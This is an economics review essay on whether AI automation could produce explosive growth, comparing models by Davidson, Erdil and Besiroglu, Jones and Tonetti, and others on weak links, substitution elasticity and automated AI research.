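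The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by initial population. But five regions are a small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. Figures for ancient output are also very uncertain. Many economists see a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution instead of a steady acceleration. A model of steady acceleration fitted by Davidson's colleague David Roodman underpredicted how fast growth rose at that time. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

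### How much weak links would allow

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) quantified the argument, starting with AI that could replace people in both research and production. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β, growth explodes if a 1 percent increase in everything the economy can build, including AI workers, raises output by more than about 0.68 percent. This is the two-thirds threshold for goods production in another form. Economists usually expect a figure close to 1 percent, or roughly constant returns to scale.

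Their second argument is that an economy could grow rapidly without new ideas, just by adding AI workers. They estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. The growth estimate leaves out the cost of robots, and it fails at those prices if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed.

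In their third argument, some tasks will always need people. In the example above, unlimited design at most doubles output. If the designers retrain as assemblers, assembly doubles too, and output can quadruple. If only a tenth of all tasks need people and σ is still one half, output can rise a hundredfold. That is growth of 58 percent a year if the rise takes ten years, 26 percent if it takes twenty, and 6 percent if it takes eighty. Weak links of this strength would therefore not prevent explosive growth if automation were fast enough.

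The hundredfold figure depends on machines supplying almost unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Their values for σ come from studies of how easily capital replaces labour today, which put σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Substituting one task for another could be harder. If σ is one third and people remain necessary for a quarter of tasks, output rises only eightfold.

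They considered nine objections and judged each of them unlikely or very unlikely to prevent an explosion.

- **Regulation** could slow AI down, since the largest training runs need so much hardware that governments could find and restrict them. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that such limits would last for decades as training became cheaper. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and smugglers took both abroad anyway.
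- **Physical limits** must stop growth eventually, but they seemed distant. Sunlight brings the Earth about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and only about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up. Trammell and Korinek add that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed constant, f_Y could still reach 0.95, and with research automated, growth would explode for any β below 20.
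- **Essential human tasks** include those that people want other people to do. Computers play better chess than any human, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that such tasks made up 5 to 10 percent of the economy, too few to prevent a very large rise in output.

They concluded that if AI could do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century was about as likely as not.

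Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, and Besiroglu, in the same debate, at 65 percent. Clancy worked at Open Philanthropy, which had published Davidson's report. He expected AI to raise growth, but thought that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow it down. Crops and clinical trials take time, many jobs leave no data for a machine to learn from, and builders need permits. Different obstacles would hold back different industries, though no single one would be decisive. Industries without obstacles might improve explosively, but their products would then become cheap and make up little of total output, as design does in the example. He also distrusted applying growth models so far outside the conditions they were built to explain.

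Clancy's main evidence was the past century, in which machines took over work on docks, on assembly lines and in calculation, and growth stayed at 2 percent. Besiroglu replied that each earlier machine automated a narrow piece of work and required expensive changes around it. A system that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, and firms could add computing power much faster than they could train engineers. These are good reasons to expect faster automation, which was still a prediction in 2023.

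Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, objected that explosive growth would require businesses to adopt AI without friction. Electricity took about fifty years, from the 1890s to the 1940s, to replace steam power. But if AI spread that slowly and still raised output a hundredfold, growth would average almost 10 percent a year, well short of 30 percent but far above anything the United States has sustained.

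## How quickly growth could rise: models and evidence of 2025 and 2026

The forecasts of 2021 to 2024 relied on guesses about how fast machines take over tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure this speed for the American economy since 1950 and used their results to simulate the future. The paper is still a draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, sets out the calculations in full, and Jones has since presented simulations in which growth rises slightly faster.

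### Seventy years of automation

In their model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. TFP growth is therefore

TFP growth = b + s_K·m

Here s_K is capital's share of income, and m is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points per year. The remainder, b, is what growth would be if machines improved no faster than people.

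Official statistics give TFP growth in private business (1.2 percent a year since 1950) and capital's share (35 percent on average), but not b or m. To separate them, Jones and Tonetti need θ, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, and output per worker rises by θ/(1 − σ) a year even if they get no better at any task. With θ at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, this increase is 2.4 percent a year. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent. Automation accounts for all of this growth, so b is about −0.1 and m is at least 3.6 points a year.

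If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 percent in 2023, so even rapid progress in machines would have added little to growth.

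In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called their estimates of θ, which come from ChatGPT, the key "weak link" in their results. They asked ChatGPT to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If the true θ is half as large, automation explains only 1.2 of the 2.3 points, b rises to 1.1, and the lower bound on m falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines' faster improvement might then explain almost none of TFP growth. The choice of σ matters less. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation would still have removed at least 57 percent of growth.

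The evidence that σ is below 1 is better. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to the owners of computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

### The value of unlimited software

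To see how much σ matters, suppose a group of tasks that makes up a share s of the economy becomes infinitely productive overnight.

1. When σ is below 1, output raised to the power −(1 − σ)/σ is a weighted sum of the quantities of each task raised to the same power. Measured relative to today, the weights are shares of spending.
2. An infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the improved tasks drop out of the sum. What remains is 1 − s.
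3. Undoing the power gives the factor by which output rises: (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Infinitely productive tasks | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid work, 1/3 of GDP | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to represent AI that does all cognitive work. Conversable Economist reports a similar example from Jones's published article, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result only if σ is about 0.2, so weak links limit output even more in the published example.

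These gains are small partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining work. If all the displaced cognitive workers moved into physical work and did it as well as those already there, the number of physical workers would double. With σ at 0.3, the same equation gives a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19. Even this would be a single increase in the level of output. Lasting faster growth would require machines to keep taking over more tasks.

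### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti's simulations include this continuing automation and the feedback between machines and ideas. The simulations use a β of 3, the estimate for the whole economy, and population growth of 1 percent.

In the first simulation, automation continues as it has since 1950. Growth of income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where m is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those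 tasks.

The difference between the two depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Approximately,

Φ = (0.5% + θ/(1 − σ))/3%

where 0.5 percent is people's own improvement and 3 percent is the initial growth of total output. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth in income per person tends to Φn/(1 − Φ) when Φ is below 1, and explodes when Φ is above 1. The computer simulation has a Φ of about 2.

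Based on historical patterns, Φ is 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches this rate very slowly. The long-run rate is also very uncertain, because it is sensitive to Φ, which depends on ChatGPT's estimate of θ. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and a Φ slightly above 1 would give explosive growth. The slow start is more reliable, because growth in this simulation barely changes for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks, nearly all, or all but 3 percent.

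The estimates have been revised both down and up. In January, the historical simulation in Version 0.3 put incomes in 2060 at 19 percent above trend. In March, the figure was 13 percent. In slides for a talk on 1 May, Jones showed a gain of 15 percent at the same point on the path, and growth in the computer simulation reached 13 percent, compared with 9.6 percent previously.

In "A.I. and Our Economic Future", an article for a wider audience published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, Jones concludes that AI could well accelerate growth, but that large gains will have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Harm could come sooner, because damage to one essential link can be very costly, for example if a criminal uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to break into the financial system. In the slides he adds that a change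 that takes thirty years instead of five can still be enormous, and that he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### An explosion from partial automation

In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek reached a more dramatic result on the question they had posed in the title of a 2025 manuscript, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also lists an affiliation with the AI company Anthropic in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

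Their model gives separate treatment to research on software, on chips and on everything else, and progress in one field can speed up research in the others. A simplified version of the explosion condition, with λ at 1 and machines doing the same share f of tasks in goods production and in every kind of research, is

f·(1/β_chips + 1/β_software + 1/β_other + 1) > 1

If machines do a share f of research, a 1 percent rise in effective computing power raises research input by f percent. Chips can then become f/β_chips percent better before the growing difficulty of research cancels the extra effort. Better chips, better software and a larger stock of hardware all raise effective computing power. If together they raise it by more than the original 1 percent, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

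| Term | Feedback | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/β_chips | Computers help design better chips | 5 (β of 0.2) |
| 1/β_software | Computers help write better software | about 1 (β of about 1) |
| 1/β_other | Computers improve other technology, which raises output and pays for more hardware | 0.33 (β of 3) |
| 1 | Computers produce goods directly, which also pays for more hardware | 1 |

The terms add up to 7.3, so growth explodes if f is above about 14 percent. Davidson and his co-authors put the threshold at 13 percent. If machines take over only chip research, the condition is f > β_chips, which gives their threshold of 20 percent. If machines take over only software research, even complete automation is borderline, which is why the software β used here is about 1.

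The chip term dominates the sum, so the low threshold depends mainly on Bloom and colleagues' study of Moore's Law. Under their main alternative measures of chip research, effort rose 8- to 26-fold, and the threshold for chip research would vary only between about 14 and 22 percent. A greater uncertainty is whether chips will remain as easy to improve as they were between 1971 and 2014.

The American economy is still well below the 13 percent threshold if we count only the tasks that computers do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81 percent of tasks, but the threshold depends on feedback through computing, and better software does not make a combine harvester cut wheat faster. When σ is 1, the share of tasks that computers do equals their share of income, which is about 3 percent.

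### Why the two models disagree

Both papers take β to be near 3 for the whole economy, so the difficulty of finding ideas does not explain the gap between them. Jones and Tonetti do not separate software from chips, but their simulation has a similar effect because a 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 10 percent more productive. The effective β for improving machines is therefore only 0.3, close to the 0.2 for chips.

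The larger disagreement is about σ. A fixed threshold such as 13 percent makes sense only if σ is 1. If σ is 0.3 and the share of tasks done by machines, f, stays fixed anywhere below 100 percent, the remaining human tasks eventually stop the acceleration. An explosion then requires f to keep rising fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes a model with an innovation network where growth can still explode despite bottlenecks, provided machines take over tasks quickly enough.

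The pace of automation therefore matters more than any single threshold. Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 2 percent of remaining tasks are automated each year, based on combine harvesters, industrial robots and office software. Their fast simulation starts at about 4 percent, the rate in the computer industry. Both rates come from periods when no single system could learn many different jobs.

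### Criticism of the weak-links forecasts

Dominic Coey discussed this difference in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), using Jones and Tonetti as the main example. AI researchers and company leaders expect large effects within decades or even years, while the January draft projected that output in 2040 would be only 4 percent above trend. Coey attributes the gap largely to economists' belief in weak links.

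Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, makes a more specific criticism. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The post accepts that essential tasks limit output, but argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do any of those tasks. It predicts that machines will outperform people at all economically important tasks by about 2030, including physical work such as rewiring an old building. On this view, the remaining limits would be things like energy supply, which machines can help to expand.

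This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's equations, in which growth explodes once machines do everything, so the dispute is about dates. Bayesian Investor rightly points out that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The post's case for 2030 is weaker. It relies mainly on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on a computer, and on the claim that the same trend will hold for physical work, but Bayesian Investor also describes robot software as incomplete and hardware as the main constraint. In his slides, Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason to expect delays, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them.

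Jones also offers radiology as a case where automating some tasks has not removed the need for people. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and cheaper scan reading can make the rest of it more valuable. However, Bayesian Investor's forecast is about machines that take over all of a job's tasks, which has not happened in radiology.

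### What the AI laboratories can show

Automated research should speed up progress first at AI companies. The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, provides a way to interpret evidence from them in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, and every research task is essential. In the short run, a 1 percent improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 1 percent multiplied by their share of research spending. If machines account for 40 percent of spending, making them 10 percent better speeds up progress by about 4 percent.

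This share can fall as the machines improve. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks, σ is one half, and machines and people start out equally cost-effective. Half the budget then goes to machines. If the machines become a hundred times more cost-effective, the laboratory can move most of its money to the tasks that still need people, and progress becomes 3.3 times faster. Machines' share of the budget falls to 9 percent, and improving them further has little effect because, as in the example of design and assembly, even infinitely good machines would make progress only four times faster than at the start.

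Statistics such as the percentage of a company's code that AI writes are hard to interpret because they cover one kind of task and leave out others, such as choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them. It would be more useful to know the share of all research tasks that machines can do and how much progress the same budget buys. Even a large acceleration in research would face further bottlenecks in the rest of the economy, where people have to build, test and use what the researchers find.

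Faster progress in AI systems themselves would be more direct evidence, but it would not show that research productivity had risen unless we also knew how much research effort went into it, counting people, machines and experiments. In the chip industry, progress stayed steady only because research effort rose as fast as research productivity fell. A short burst of progress could also come from a single large discovery.

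Better software would also add little to output directly. With σ at 0.5, even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. The larger effects would have to come from what better AI systems can do in other industries.

National productivity figures measure those wider effects, but with a delay. Jones's chart of income per person still follows the 2 percent line into the 2020s. This is already evidence against the computer simulation as a description of the present, because growth in that simulation exceeds 4 percent from the start. The figures are much less useful for judging the slower forecast, in which incomes are only about 3 percent above trend in 2040. An ordinary boom or recession can move incomes by more than that. The figures also cannot rule out a later explosion in growth, because growth in these models can stay close to 2 percent for years while machines take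 over the tasks whose automation later speeds it up.
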